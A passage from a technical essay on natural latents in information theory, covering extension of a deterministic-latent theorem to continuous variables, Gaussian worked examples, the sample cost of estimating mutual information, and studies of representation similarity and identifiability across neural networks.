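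Computers store numbers with finite precision. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so a list of 4,096 such numbers has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) notes that a theory of finite inputs therefore covers realistic computer implementations. Lorell's theorem also covers them, with the same constant for every number format.

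Finite precision does not make the exact activations good deterministic latents, though. The common 32-bit format has 13 more significant binary digits than the usual 16-bit one. If the last digits of a coordinate are noise independent of X, switching from the 16-bit format to the 32-bit one adds about 13 bits to H(Γ|X) for that coordinate, while the stochastic errors hardly change. Storing an abstraction more precisely should not make it much worse, so a useful theorem should also hold in the limit of infinite precision.

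### Refining the cells

A short argument extends Lorell's theorem to continuous observables when I(X;Y) is finite. The idea is to divide X and Y into cells, apply the finite theorem to the cell labels, and then make the cells smaller.

At stage n, we cut the range from −n to n of every coordinate into cells of width 2⁻ⁿ, with one more cell for everything beyond each end. Let Xₙ and Yₙ be the labels of the cells that contain X and Y. The information lost by rounding is

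δₙ = I(X;Y) − I(Xₙ;Yₙ)

If I(X;Y) is finite, δₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, because these cells eventually separate any two values. The chain rule splits the loss into two parts:

δₙ = I(X;Yₙ|Xₙ) + I(X;Y|Yₙ)

Let V be any stochastic latent for the original X and Y, with total error ε. The argument has three steps.

1. **Round the observables.** The mediation error of V can't rise, because Xₙ and Yₙ cannot share more information given V than X and Y do. The redundancy errors can rise, because Yₙ may predict Xₙ less well than the exact Y does. By the chain rule, I(V;Xₙ|Yₙ) ≤ I(V;X|Y) + I(Xₙ;Y|Yₙ), and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The two extra terms add up to at most δₙ, so V has a total error of at most ε + δₙ for the rounded observables.
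2. **Apply the finite theorem.** Some function Γ of Xₙ and Yₙ has a total deterministic error of at most C(ε + δₙ). This is true even if V is a real number, because some latent with finitely many values has a total error no larger than V's for the rounded observables.
3. **Restore the exact observables.** Knowing X is at least as good as knowing its cell, so H(Γ|X) ≤ H(Γ|Xₙ), and likewise for Y. The mediation error can rise, because X and Y may share information inside the cells. But since the cell labels determine Γ, the chain rule limits the increase to δₙ.

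Together, these give

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ Cε + (C + 1)δₙ

As the cells shrink, the last term vanishes. If ε is positive, then for any constant C′ greater than C, fine enough cells give a Γ with finitely many values and a total error of at most C′ε. If ε is zero, grouping values by their distribution for V gives Γ directly, as in the exact argument. The bound with constant 96 for finite alphabets therefore extends to real-valued observables, including vectors of any length, with any constant above 96.

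This works only if the constant in the finite theorem is universal. Suppose the constant were instead the logarithm of the number of cells. For a single real number, each halving of the cell width would raise the logarithm by about 1 and the bound by about ε. With a thousand coordinates, it would raise the bound by about 1,000ε. As the cells shrank, δₙ would go to zero but the bound would go to infinity. We could stop at some intermediate width, but the result would then depend on the number of coordinates and on how quickly δₙ fell for the distribution.

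A universal constant does not grow as the cells shrink, so the cells can be very small. For two noisy measurements of the same quantity with Gaussian errors, cells a hundredth as wide as the noise lose about 0.00001 bits. With C = 96, this loss adds about 0.001 bits to the bound.

### When the observables share infinite information

If I(X;Y) is infinite, δₙ is infinite at every stage, because finitely many cells can capture only a finite amount of information. The argument then gives no bound.

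The simplest example is a random real number X with an exact copy Y. X is a perfect stochastic natural latent, with ε = 0. But any Γ with finitely many values leaves infinitely many digits that X and Y still share, so its mediation error is infinite. A Γ with infinitely many values can work here, since we can choose Γ = X. A version of the theorem that allowed such latents might hold more generally, but it would need a different proof.

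Two layers of the same deterministic network can share infinite information if the network has a continuous input. So can two overlapping parts of an image, if we treat the brightness of a shared pixel as a real number. Observables with separate sources of noise usually share only finite information. For example, two thermometers with independent Gaussian errors share finite information about a temperature, however small the errors are.

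### Two noisy measurements

Let X and Y be standard normal variables with correlation ρ between 0 and 1, and suppose they are jointly Gaussian. They share

I(X;Y) = ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²))

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) gives an explicit latent that mediates perfectly between them:

X = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) N₁

Y = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) N₂

Here W, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. We can think of W as the true temperature and X and Y as two thermometer readings. W contains ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) bits about the two readings together, which is Wyner's common information. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* notes that this quantity can be arbitrarily large for continuous variables, whereas the alphabet size limits it for discrete ones.

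The redundancy errors of W stay small:

I(W;X|Y) = I(W;Y|X) = ½ log₂(1 + ρ)

Each approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. When both thermometers are very accurate, adding a second reading to the first halves the variance of our temperature estimate. This adds half a bit of information whether the readings are accurate to a tenth of a degree or a millionth. The same half bit appeared in the example of the coin with unknown bias, because each batch of 1,000 flips is a noisy measurement of the bias.

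W has a total error close to 1 bit when ρ is close to 1, and no latent that mediates perfectly can have a smaller one. A latent that mediates slightly less well can. In *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, Sula and Gastpar (2019) proved that, among all latents whose mediation error is within a given limit, a Gaussian latent contains the least information about X and Y.

This also settles which latent has the smallest total error, because for any latent V,

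total error = I(V;X,Y) − I(X;Y) + 2 I(X;Y|V)

For Gaussian latents, we can write the total error in terms of α, the correlation that remains between X and Y once we know V:

total error = log₂(1 + ρ) − ½ log₂(1 − α) − (3/2) log₂(1 + α)

If ρ is at least ½, the total error is smallest at α = ½, where it equals log₂(1 + ρ) − 0.38 bits. This minimum approaches 0.62 bits as ρ approaches 1. If ρ is below ½, the best latent is a constant.

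In that limit, the best latent is equivalent to a third thermometer reading, as noisy as the other two. The three readings are then interchangeable, so the mediation error and both redundancy errors each equal ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits. A noisy reading makes a better natural latent than the true temperature because the true temperature contains fine detail that neither thermometer can measure accurately on its own, and some noise hides that detail.

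### Rounding to the width of the noise

Neither W nor the third reading is a deterministic natural latent, because both are real numbers that X determines only approximately. We can get a deterministic one by rounding X. Let σ = √(1 − ρ²), the standard deviation of X given Y, and let Γ be X rounded to cells of width w. X determines Γ exactly, so only two errors remain. The table gives their values, rounded to two decimal places, in the limit as ρ approaches 1.

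| Cell width | H(Γ\|Y) (bits) | I(X;Y\|Γ) (bits) | Total error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 5.37 | 0.00 | 5.37 |
| σ | 2.10 | 0.06 | 2.16 |
| 3.5σ | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 10σ | 0.26 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| 100σ | 0.03 | 4.62 | 4.65 |

Very small cells record digits that can't be predicted from Y, while very large ones discard information that X and Y share. With cells as wide as the noise, the total error is 2.16 bits. The best width is about 3.5 times the noise, which gives 1.25 bits, twice the error of the best stochastic latent. Another function of X and Y might have a smaller error.

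For this family, then, a deterministic latent has at most about twice the error of a stochastic one when ρ is near 1. The universal theorem gives a much weaker bound, about 60 bits with C = 96 and ε = 0.62. A constant latent satisfies that bound unless the mutual information between X and Y exceeds 60 bits, which would require a correlation within about 10⁻³⁶ of 1.

### Many coordinates

Now let X and Y each be a list of d numbers, where the d pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) are independent and have the same correlation ρ. As with the independent containers of gas, the smallest stochastic error is exactly d times the smallest error for one pair. If we round each coordinate of X separately, the deterministic errors add up too.

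| Correlation 0.999 | One pair (bits) | 4,096 pairs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | 4.48 | 18,400 |
| Smallest stochastic error | 0.62 | 2,550 |
| Error after rounding X | 1.25 | 5,100 |

The errors grow with the number of pairs, but the ratio between the last two rows stays at about 2. Someone who knew only Y would be uncertain about thousands of bits of the rounded latent, even though each coordinate contributes less than one bit. The rounded latent still explains most of what the two lists have in common.

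The length of the lists matters less when their coordinates are not independent. Sula and Gastpar point out that suitable linear changes of variables turn any two jointly Gaussian vectors into independent pairs, each with its own correlation. These changes preserve mutual information. The smallest total error is then a sum over the pairs, and uncorrelated pairs add nothing. If two lists of 4,096 numbers reduce to ten pairs with correlation 0.999 and 4,086 uncorrelated pairs, the smallest stochastic error is about 6.2 bits, compared with 45 bits of shared information.

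Weak correlations can still add up. If the other 4,086 pairs each have a correlation of 0.05, the best latent leaves them all out, because the 0.0018 bits shared within each pair are not worth recording. But together these pairs leave 7.4 bits unexplained, more than the total error from the ten strong pairs.

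## Checking the conditions in trained networks from samples

For two Gaussian measurements with a known correlation, we can calculate every error of a latent exactly. With a trained network, we usually have only samples, such as passages of text, images or lists of activations. Lorell's theorem has the same constant for every alphabet, but the number of samples needed to check its premises can grow very quickly with alphabet size.

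To show that a latent's total error is below the required 1% or so of the mutual information I(X;Y), we need an upper bound on the error and a lower bound on I(X;Y).

### Guaranteeing that two variables share a lot

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on such lower bounds. Take any method that computes a number from N samples of X and Y, and suppose that for every possible distribution, this number is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then, if N is at least 50, the number is also at most

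2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%, however much information X and Y really share. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. With a trillion samples, the limit is 60 nats, or 87 bits.

The proof uses the fact that rare values almost never repeat in a sample. If a variable has far more than N² possible values, we can move the probability of its rarest values onto a few times N² values, and N samples will probably look the same as before. But the new distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N nats plus a constant. A method that is valid for every distribution therefore can't guarantee more entropy than this from such a sample, or more mutual information, since mutual information can't exceed entropy.

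To guarantee that two passages share 100 bits, we would need at least 90 trillion samples. For 1,000 bits, we would need about 10¹⁴⁹.

McAllester and Stratos also prove a stricter limit of ln N nats, or 40 bits for a trillion samples. It applies when we know the probability of every pair (x,y) but can learn about X and Y separately only by sampling. A language model comes close to this setting, which they call awkward. The model gives the probability of any two consecutive passages, but finding the probability of the second alone means summing over every possible first passage.

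An estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate, and most practical methods give up the guarantee.

### Guaranteeing that an error is small

Upper bounds are even harder to guarantee. Suppose X and Y each have M equally likely values. They might be independent, or a fixed random one-to-one code might determine Y from X. Samples from the two cases look exactly alike unless a value repeats, which is unlikely until the number of samples, N, approaches the square root of M. Yet X and Y share no information in the first case and log₂ M bits in the second. If X and Y could be any passages of 1,000 tokens, the difference is 16,600 bits.

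Deterministic redundancy is much easier to check. We can train a classifier to predict Γ from Y, and its average surprise on new examples will be at least H(Γ|Y), apart from sampling error. For example, suppose Γ is one of 50 topics and the classifier always gives each topic a probability of at least 0.0001. Its surprise on any example is then at most 13.3 bits. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 41,000 new examples are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that H(Γ|Y) is no more than 0.1 bits above the measured average. The number of examples needed does not depend on the length of the passages.

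We can't use the same shortcut for mediation, because the mediation error is H(Y|Γ) − H(Y|X,Γ), and bounding it from above requires a lower bound on H(Y|X,Γ). McAllester and Stratos's limit applies to lower bounds on entropy too. With a trillion samples, we could guarantee at most about 87 bits of H(Y|X,Γ), while H(Y|Γ) may be thousands of bits for a long passage.

Smaller alphabets make the problem manageable. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, studied how many samples it takes to tell whether X and Y are independent given Z or at least a total variation distance ε from any distribution with that property. When X and Y are binary and Z has n values, the answer is, up to a constant factor,

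max(n^(1/2)/ε², min(n^(7/8)/ε, n^(6/7)/ε^(8/7)))

For each value of Z, X and Y are independent exactly when p₀₀p₁₁ = p₀₁p₁₀, where pᵢⱼ is the probability that X = i and Y = j given that value of Z. The test estimates (p₀₀p₁₁ − p₀₁p₁₀)². Each term in the expansion of this square is a product of four probabilities, so an unbiased estimate needs at least four samples with the same value of Z. The test then compares a weighted sum of these estimates with a threshold.

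When all three variables have n values and ε is fixed, the number of samples needed grows as n^(7/4). For n = 10,000, this is about 10 million, up to a constant factor, while the full table has a trillion cells. But the stochastic redundancy errors condition on an observable, and if that observable is a long passage, we may never see the same passage four times.

*Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) gives a test that measures distance from independence in the units used for natural latents. It distinguishes I(X;Y|Z) = 0 from I(X;Y|Z) ≥ ε, and takes about n^(7/4)/ε samples when each of the three variables has n values. If we sort X and Y into 1,000 categories each and Γ is one of 50 topics, testing for a mediation error of 0.01 bits takes about 3 million samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

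This test has two limitations when applied to natural latents. First, sorting passages into categories can hide information that the passages share, so the mediation error may be much larger for the full passages than for the categories. Second, passing is good evidence that a latent's error is below ε, but a useful latent with an error between 0 and ε may still fail.

Measuring shared information can take many more samples than detecting it. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, from 2013, gives a sample size that is always enough for a chosen accuracy and that grows with the product of the two alphabet sizes. By its formula, about 180 billion samples are enough to measure I(X;Y) to within 0.1 bits when X and Y have 1,000 values each. The test of Seyfried and colleagues needs only about 14,000, again up to constant and logarithmic factors, to distinguish independence from 0.1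 bits of shared information.

### Continuous conditioning variables

A statistical test of conditional independence is valid at the 5% level if it wrongly finds dependence at most 5% of the time. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when the conditioning variable Z is continuous, such a test also finds real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random with 5% probability. This holds for every joint distribution with a density, however strong the dependence and however large the sample.

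The reason is similar to the one for the scrambled copy. Suppose X is a yes-or-no variable, and the distant decimal places of Z contain a coded version of it. Z then determines X, so X and Y are independent given Z. But to someone without the code, those decimal places look like noise, and the samples look like ones in which X and Y are dependent given Z. A valid test must not report dependence in the coded case, so it can't report dependence when X and Y really are dependent given Z either.

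If Z has only two values, we can test whether X and Y are independent at each value separately. If there is no Z, we can shuffle the values of Y among the samples and see whether the original pairing shows a stronger relationship than the shuffled ones. But if every sample has a different value of Z, shuffling Y within each value of Z leaves the data unchanged.

Shah and Peters propose a test that works under extra assumptions. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z by regression and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test is approximately valid for large samples if the regressions are accurate enough, which mainly requires the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/N. But it can miss dependence that isn't a correlation. If X is standard normal, Y = X² and Z is irrelevant, the prediction errors are uncorrelated even though X determines Y.

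### Practical estimates and their assumptions

*Neural estimators* train a network to tell real pairs (x,y) from shuffled ones, or to score real pairs more highly. The better the network can do this, the more information X and Y must share. Dorent and colleagues review several such methods. One of the best known, InfoNCE, picks the true partner of x out of a batch of b candidates. Its estimate cannot exceed log₂ b bits, so a batch of 1,024 limits it to 10 bits. Another, MINE, has no such limit, but it has to estimate the average of an exponential, and outcomes too rare to appear in the sample can dominate that average. The original MINE paper included a proof that a moderate number of samples was enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof.

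Dorent and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to convert a classifier's loss into a lower bound on mutual information. For example, an average loss of 0.1 nats implies at least 4.3 bits. Establishing 100 bits this way would require a loss below about 3 × 10⁻²⁹ nats, which no realistic sample could confirm.

These methods can show that a latent's error is large, but not that it is small. A low estimate might mean that the variables share little information, or that the network has not learned to detect what they share.

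McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the difference of two entropies instead. We could train one language model to predict Y without X and another to predict Y given X, then subtract the second model's average cross-entropy loss from the first's. This can produce large estimates from a feasible amount of data, but the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because each loss exceeds the corresponding entropy by an unknown amount. If one model's excess loss is 0.01 bits per token larger than the other's, the estimate for a 1,000-token passage is off by 10 bits.

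Researchers can also compress the data before estimating mutual information. An autoencoder, a network that passes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, might reduce each image to a few numbers, from which simpler methods can estimate the mutual information. By the data processing inequality, compression cannot increase mutual information, so the result is close to the original value only if the discarded detail contained little shared information.

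*Sliced mutual information* projects X and Y onto random directions, measures the information between the two resulting numbers, and averages over many directions, so it doesn't require choosing a compression. It is much easier to estimate in high dimensions than mutual information, but it is a different quantity. Suppose X and Y are lists of 4,096 independent standard normal numbers, and only their first coordinates are related, with a correlation of 0.999. They share 4.48 bits, but their sliced mutual information is about 0.00000004 bits. Deleting the other 4,095 coordinates from both lists raises it to 4.48 bits, which violates the data processing inequality that proofs about natural latents rely on.

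One could also measure *usable information*, which is how much X improves the predictions of Y made by a limited class of predictors. A predictor that cannot break the code would get no usable information from a scrambled copy. This seems close to what we want from an abstraction, and it partly answers Jenner and colleagues' objection that information theory ignores how much computation is required. But decoding the scrambled copy would increase the usable information, so this measure violates the data processing inequality too. Using it in the theory of natural latents would require proving the theorems again.

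The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an encouraging sample complexity, but for an easier problem. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, asked how many samples are enough to tell which of two known distributions produced them. If the divergence is d bits and the acceptable probability of error is α, then

ln(1/α)/(d ln 2)

samples are enough when we compare the total likelihoods under the two distributions. For d = 0.01 and α = 1%, this is 665 samples. If we instead guess from each sample separately and take a majority vote, the bound is 2 ln(1/α)/d², or about 92,000 samples. Neither number depends on alphabet size. However, someone checking a latent's redundancy would usually know neither the true distribution nor the resampled one, and learning them from data brings the dependence on alphabet size back.

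### Similarity scores and what inflates them

Most evidence about whether networks learn the same abstractions comes instead from comparing how two networks internally arrange the same inputs, or matched inputs such as images and their captions.

To compute *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) between two networks, we subtract each network's average activation from its activation for every input, then tabulate the inner products between the centred activations for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as vectors. A score of 1 means that the tables are identical apart from scale. *Nearest-neighbour overlap* finds the k other inputs closest to each input in each network and computes the fraction that the two lists have in common.

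CKA can be high for completely unrelated networks. In a very wide network with random activations, the activation vectors for different inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the only large entries in the table of their inner products are on the diagonal. Two such tables look alike whatever the inputs are. If each of n inputs has d independent random activations in each network, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 activations, this is 0.80 for 1,024 inputs and 0.004 for a million. Real activations vary mainly in fewer directions, so the CKA expected by chance is lower.

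Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that width and depth both inflate similarity scores. The chance level of CKA grows roughly as d/n, while that of nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their highest score is more likely to be high by chance.

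Their correction is to shuffle the inputs of one network many times and recompute the highest score after each shuffle, using the same shuffled order for every layer. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(observed score − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Unrelated networks then usually score zero, and identical ones still score 1.

### Are representations converging?

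In 2024, Huh and three co-authors proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence was that more capable language models had a higher nearest-neighbour overlap with vision models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes their remark that CKA showed only "a very weak trend of alignment between models".

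Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models. Correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall layout or on exact distances, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

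Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. They kept 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections.

| Collection size | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 10 | Chance level, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photo of a car, or of its caption, may be any other vehicle. In a large one, the photo's nearest neighbour in the vision model shows a car in the same pose, while the caption's nearest neighbour in the language model is about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the size of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same.

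They also tested 55 language models and found that recent models no longer followed the original trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Their overlap with vision models had levelled off. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that convergence is not only local. They connected all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two networks had in common. After correction, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. Giving less weight to links whose lengths differed between networks necessarily lowered the scores, but it also weakened the trend with model size.

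Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, questioned several of these interpretations. Every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that the vision and language models shared. Comparing the trees is therefore mostly another way to measure local agreement. Shi and colleagues also showed that correcting the highest score over all layers can remove a real trend in CKA. The threshold τ comes from whichever layers score highest after shuffling, and these need not be the layers that match best. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers at the middle or end of the network, the corrected trend did not change sign. They concluded that global convergence is still an open question.

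Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models drops in larger collections. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the finer scale of the comparison, because the ten nearest neighbours cover a much smaller distance in a larger collection. But Koepke and colleagues also found that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their overlap in the same collections. I think this is good evidence that images and text lead networks to similar broad categories but different fine distinctions.

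If we treat an image and its caption as two observables, a broad category such as "car" is nearly redundant, because either observable usually determines it. But it is probably a poor mediator, since they may also share information about the car's colour and the setting. So these results are more relevant to redundancy than to mediation.

Similarity scores also depend on distances, which can change without changing the information in a network. Two networks could therefore contain the same natural latent and still have a low similarity score.

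### What a direct test would involve

None of these studies measured the mediation and redundancy errors of a latent in a trained model. For a language model, a direct test seems possible in at least one case. Let X be a passage, let Y be the model's own continuation of it, and let Γ be a label computed from X, such as its topic. H(Γ|X) is then zero, and a classifier that predicts Γ from Y gives an upper bound on H(Γ|Y). The mediation error is

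I(X;Y|Γ) = H(Y|Γ) − H(Y|X)

Because the model provides exact probabilities for each next token, we can estimate H(Y|X) by averaging over continuations, without seeing any passage twice. To bound H(Y|Γ) from above, we can train a second model to predict Y from Γ alone and measure its average log loss. Subtracting the estimate of H(Y|X) from this loss gives an upper bound on the mediation error, apart from sampling error. The general limits do not rule this out, because they apply when we don't know the probability of Y given X.

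The bound is too high by exactly the amount that the second model falls short of the best possible predictions. With a shortfall of 0.01 bits per token, a perfect mediator of 1,000-token passages would appear to have an error of 10 bits. With C = 96, Lorell's theorem would then be informative only if the passages shared at least 960 bits.

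## Two models that predict almost alike

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same joint distribution to X and Y, though Wentworth and Lorell point out that the two agents may disagree about everything else. No two trained models agree exactly, even about one pair of passages, so we need to know how a small disagreement affects the theorem's conclusion.

Let P_A and P_B be Alice's and Bob's distributions over the pair (X,Y), and let δ = D(P_A‖P_B), the average number of extra bits needed to encode each pair using Bob's model if Alice's is right.

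### Exact mediators

Suppose that Bob's latent Λ mediates exactly in his own model. To find out how well it mediates in Alice's, we can draw X and Y from her distribution and then draw Λ from Bob's distribution for the latent given those values. The result differs from Bob's model only in how often each pair (x,y) occurs. By the chain rule, its KL divergence from Bob's model is therefore exactly δ, and factorization transfer gives

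I_A(X;Y|Λ) ≤ δ

where the subscript shows whose distribution we average over. If Γ is Alice's natural latent, then

H_A(Γ|Λ) ≤ δ + H_A(Γ|X) + H_A(Γ|Y)

So Alice needs at most δ extra bits because of the disagreement, whatever the alphabet. But δ usually grows with the length of the text. If Bob's model uses an extra 0.01 bits per token, δ is 20 bits for two passages of 1,000 tokens each.

### Approximate mediators and the blank-or-string example

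Few latents in a trained model mediate exactly. Suppose Λ has a mediation error of ε_B in Bob's model. The same argument now gives

I_A(X;Y|Λ) ≤ δ + E_A[i_B], where i_B = log₂( P_B(x,y|λ) / (P_B(x|λ) P_B(y|λ)) )

The average of i_B over Bob's distribution is ε_B. Its average over Alice's distribution can be far larger, because she may assign much higher probability than Bob does to the outcomes that Λ explains badly.

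For example, suppose X and Y are usually both blank but sometimes contain the same random string of 10,000 bits. Alice gives a string appearing a probability of 0.001, and Bob gives it 0.000001. Bob's latent records only whether a string appeared.

This latent works well for Bob. When a string appears, the latent leaves 10,000 shared bits unexplained, but in his model a string appears with probability one in a million, so ε_B is only 0.01 bits. The two models are also very close, with a KL divergence of 0.0085 bits in one direction and 0.0014 bits in the other, and a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.001 bits.

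In Alice's model, X and Y are always identical, so the content of X is an exact natural latent. It has 10.01 bits of entropy, and Bob's latent misses 10 of them. If the two models had agreed exactly, the theorem would have limited the loss to 0.01 bits.

Longer strings make this worse. In each row below, Alice's probability is 0.001, and Bob's is small enough to keep ε_B at 0.01 bits.

| Length of the string (bits) | Bob's probability | δ (bits) | What Bob's latent misses in Alice's model (bits) |
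|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0085 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.025 | 1,000,000 |

We can also hold δ steady. With the million-bit string, lowering Alice's probability to 0.0006 brings δ back to 0.0087 bits, but Bob's latent still misses 600 bits. So no function of δ and ε_B can bound the loss for every alphabet.

Continuity bounds on entropy limit the mediation error in Alice's model, but the limit depends on the size of the alphabet. If δ and ε_B are both 0.01 bits, the bounds allow an error of about 1,960 bits for passages of 1,000 tokens, and 1.8 bits if X and Y are two labels with 1,000 possible values each. Alice and Bob need to agree only on the observables they choose, so choosing coarse ones is safer. Coarsening cannot move the two models further apart, but it may discard the information that made the latent interesting.

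Bob could fix this particular latent by adding the string to it. This adds only 0.01 bits of entropy in his model and makes mediation exact, so the loss in Alice's model is at most δ. But he has little incentive to do it, because he estimates that he would gain only 0.01 bits.

### Guarantees that hold for every alphabet

Two weaker guarantees do survive. One applies when the models never disagree too much about any single outcome. If Alice gives no pair (x,y) more than M times the probability that Bob does, then

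I_A(X;Y|Λ) ≤ δ + M(ε_B + 0.85√ε_B)

This holds because Pinsker's inequality limits the negative part of i_B to an average of at most 0.85√ε_B under Bob's distribution. The average of its positive part is therefore at most ε_B + 0.85√ε_B, and moving to Alice's distribution multiplies that average by at most M. With M = 2 and both errors at 0.01 bits, the bound is 0.2 bits. In the example with 10,000 bits, M is 1,000 and the bound is 95 bits.

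For long texts, M is likely to be enormous because the probability ratios for each token multiply. If Alice's probability for each token can be 1% higher than Bob's, her probability for a pair of 1,000-token passages can be 440 million times Bob's.

The other guarantee concerns how often Bob can name the value of Γ, and it places no limit on M. Suppose that in Alice's model X and Y each determine Γ exactly, so that Γ = f(X) = g(Y).

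1. By Pinsker's inequality, the joint distribution of X, Y and Λ in Alice's model is within a total variation distance of τ = 0.59(√δ + √ε_B) of a distribution Q in which Λ mediates exactly.
2. f(X) and g(Y) always agree in Alice's model, so they agree with probability at least 1 − τ under Q.
3. Given Λ, f(X) and g(Y) are independent under Q. Two independent variables cannot agree more often than the likeliest value of either one occurs. So if Bob guesses the likeliest value of f(X) given Λ, he is right with probability at least 1 − τ under Q, and at least 1 − 2τ in Alice's model.

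If X and Y determine Γ only approximately, the chance of a mistake rises by at most H_A(Γ|X) + ½H_A(Γ|Y), with both entropies in bits. This bound has no term for alphabet size. In the example with 10,000 bits, it guarantees that Bob can name Γ at least 77% of the time. He can actually name it whenever both observables are blank, which is 99.9% of the time. The ten missing bits all come from the one case in a thousand when he has no idea what the string is.

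This guarantee would be good enough for people who want to read off a label correctly most of the time, but poor for someone who mainly cares about rare events.

### Similar outputs, different representations

Identifiability theory studies a similar question about neural networks. When two networks compute the same output probabilities, how different can their internal representations be? Much of this work uses models of the form

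p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

where the *embedding* f(x) is a list of numbers that the network computes from the input, and the *unembedding* g(y) is a list of the same length for each possible output. Language models have this form, with one unembedding per token. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's embeddings are an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

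Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this conclusion can fail completely when the probabilities are only close in KL divergence. Their construction starts with a classifier in which each input's embedding is closest in direction to the unembedding of its correct label. A second classifier uses the same arrangement of positions but swaps which labels occupy them, moving each label's inputs along with it. "Truck" might be next to "car" in one classifier and next to "horse" in the other.

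Lengthening all the unembeddings makes both classifiers more confident in the same correct answers, so the KL divergence between them goes to zero. The embeddings do not change, so they remain as different as before. As the length of the unembeddings rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings stayed at or below 0.001. A mean correlation of 1 would mean that the embeddings were linear transformations of each other.

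As in the blank-or-string example, the models differ mainly on outcomes to which both assign very low probability. When a model classifies a picture of a truck, KL divergence gives little weight to whether it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to "car" or to "horse", but the geometry of the embeddings depends on it.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Truck images lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. However, the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, which is not small. The experiment shows that networks can perform equally well with dissimilar representations, but it doesn't show that this happens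 in practice when their predictions are nearly identical.

They also defined a distance that does control similarity. It rescales each model's log-probabilities by how much they vary, then measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled values varies across inputs and across labels. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of the representations' dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is now the number of coordinates in the embedding. An upper limit of 1 or more on the dissimilarity is uninformative, so the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks, whose distance was about 1.55, and 0.00012 for a model with 4,096 coordinates.

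In small synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer to each other in this distance and had more similar representations. The pattern held even where the bound was too weak to guarantee anything, so the factor of M may make the bound much looser than necessary.

### Constants in the 2026 identifiability results

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. A model's *logits* are the numbers f(x)·g(y), which equal its log-probabilities up to a constant for each input. The logit distance d is the root mean square distance between the two models' lists of logits. With m coordinates in the embedding, the mean canonical correlation is at least

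1 − d²/(m μ)

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. The dimension m does no harm here, because it is in the denominator. The danger is μ, which is close to zero if the model barely uses one of its directions.

KL divergence can also control the logit distance, but only if every label has a probability of at least τ for every input. Then

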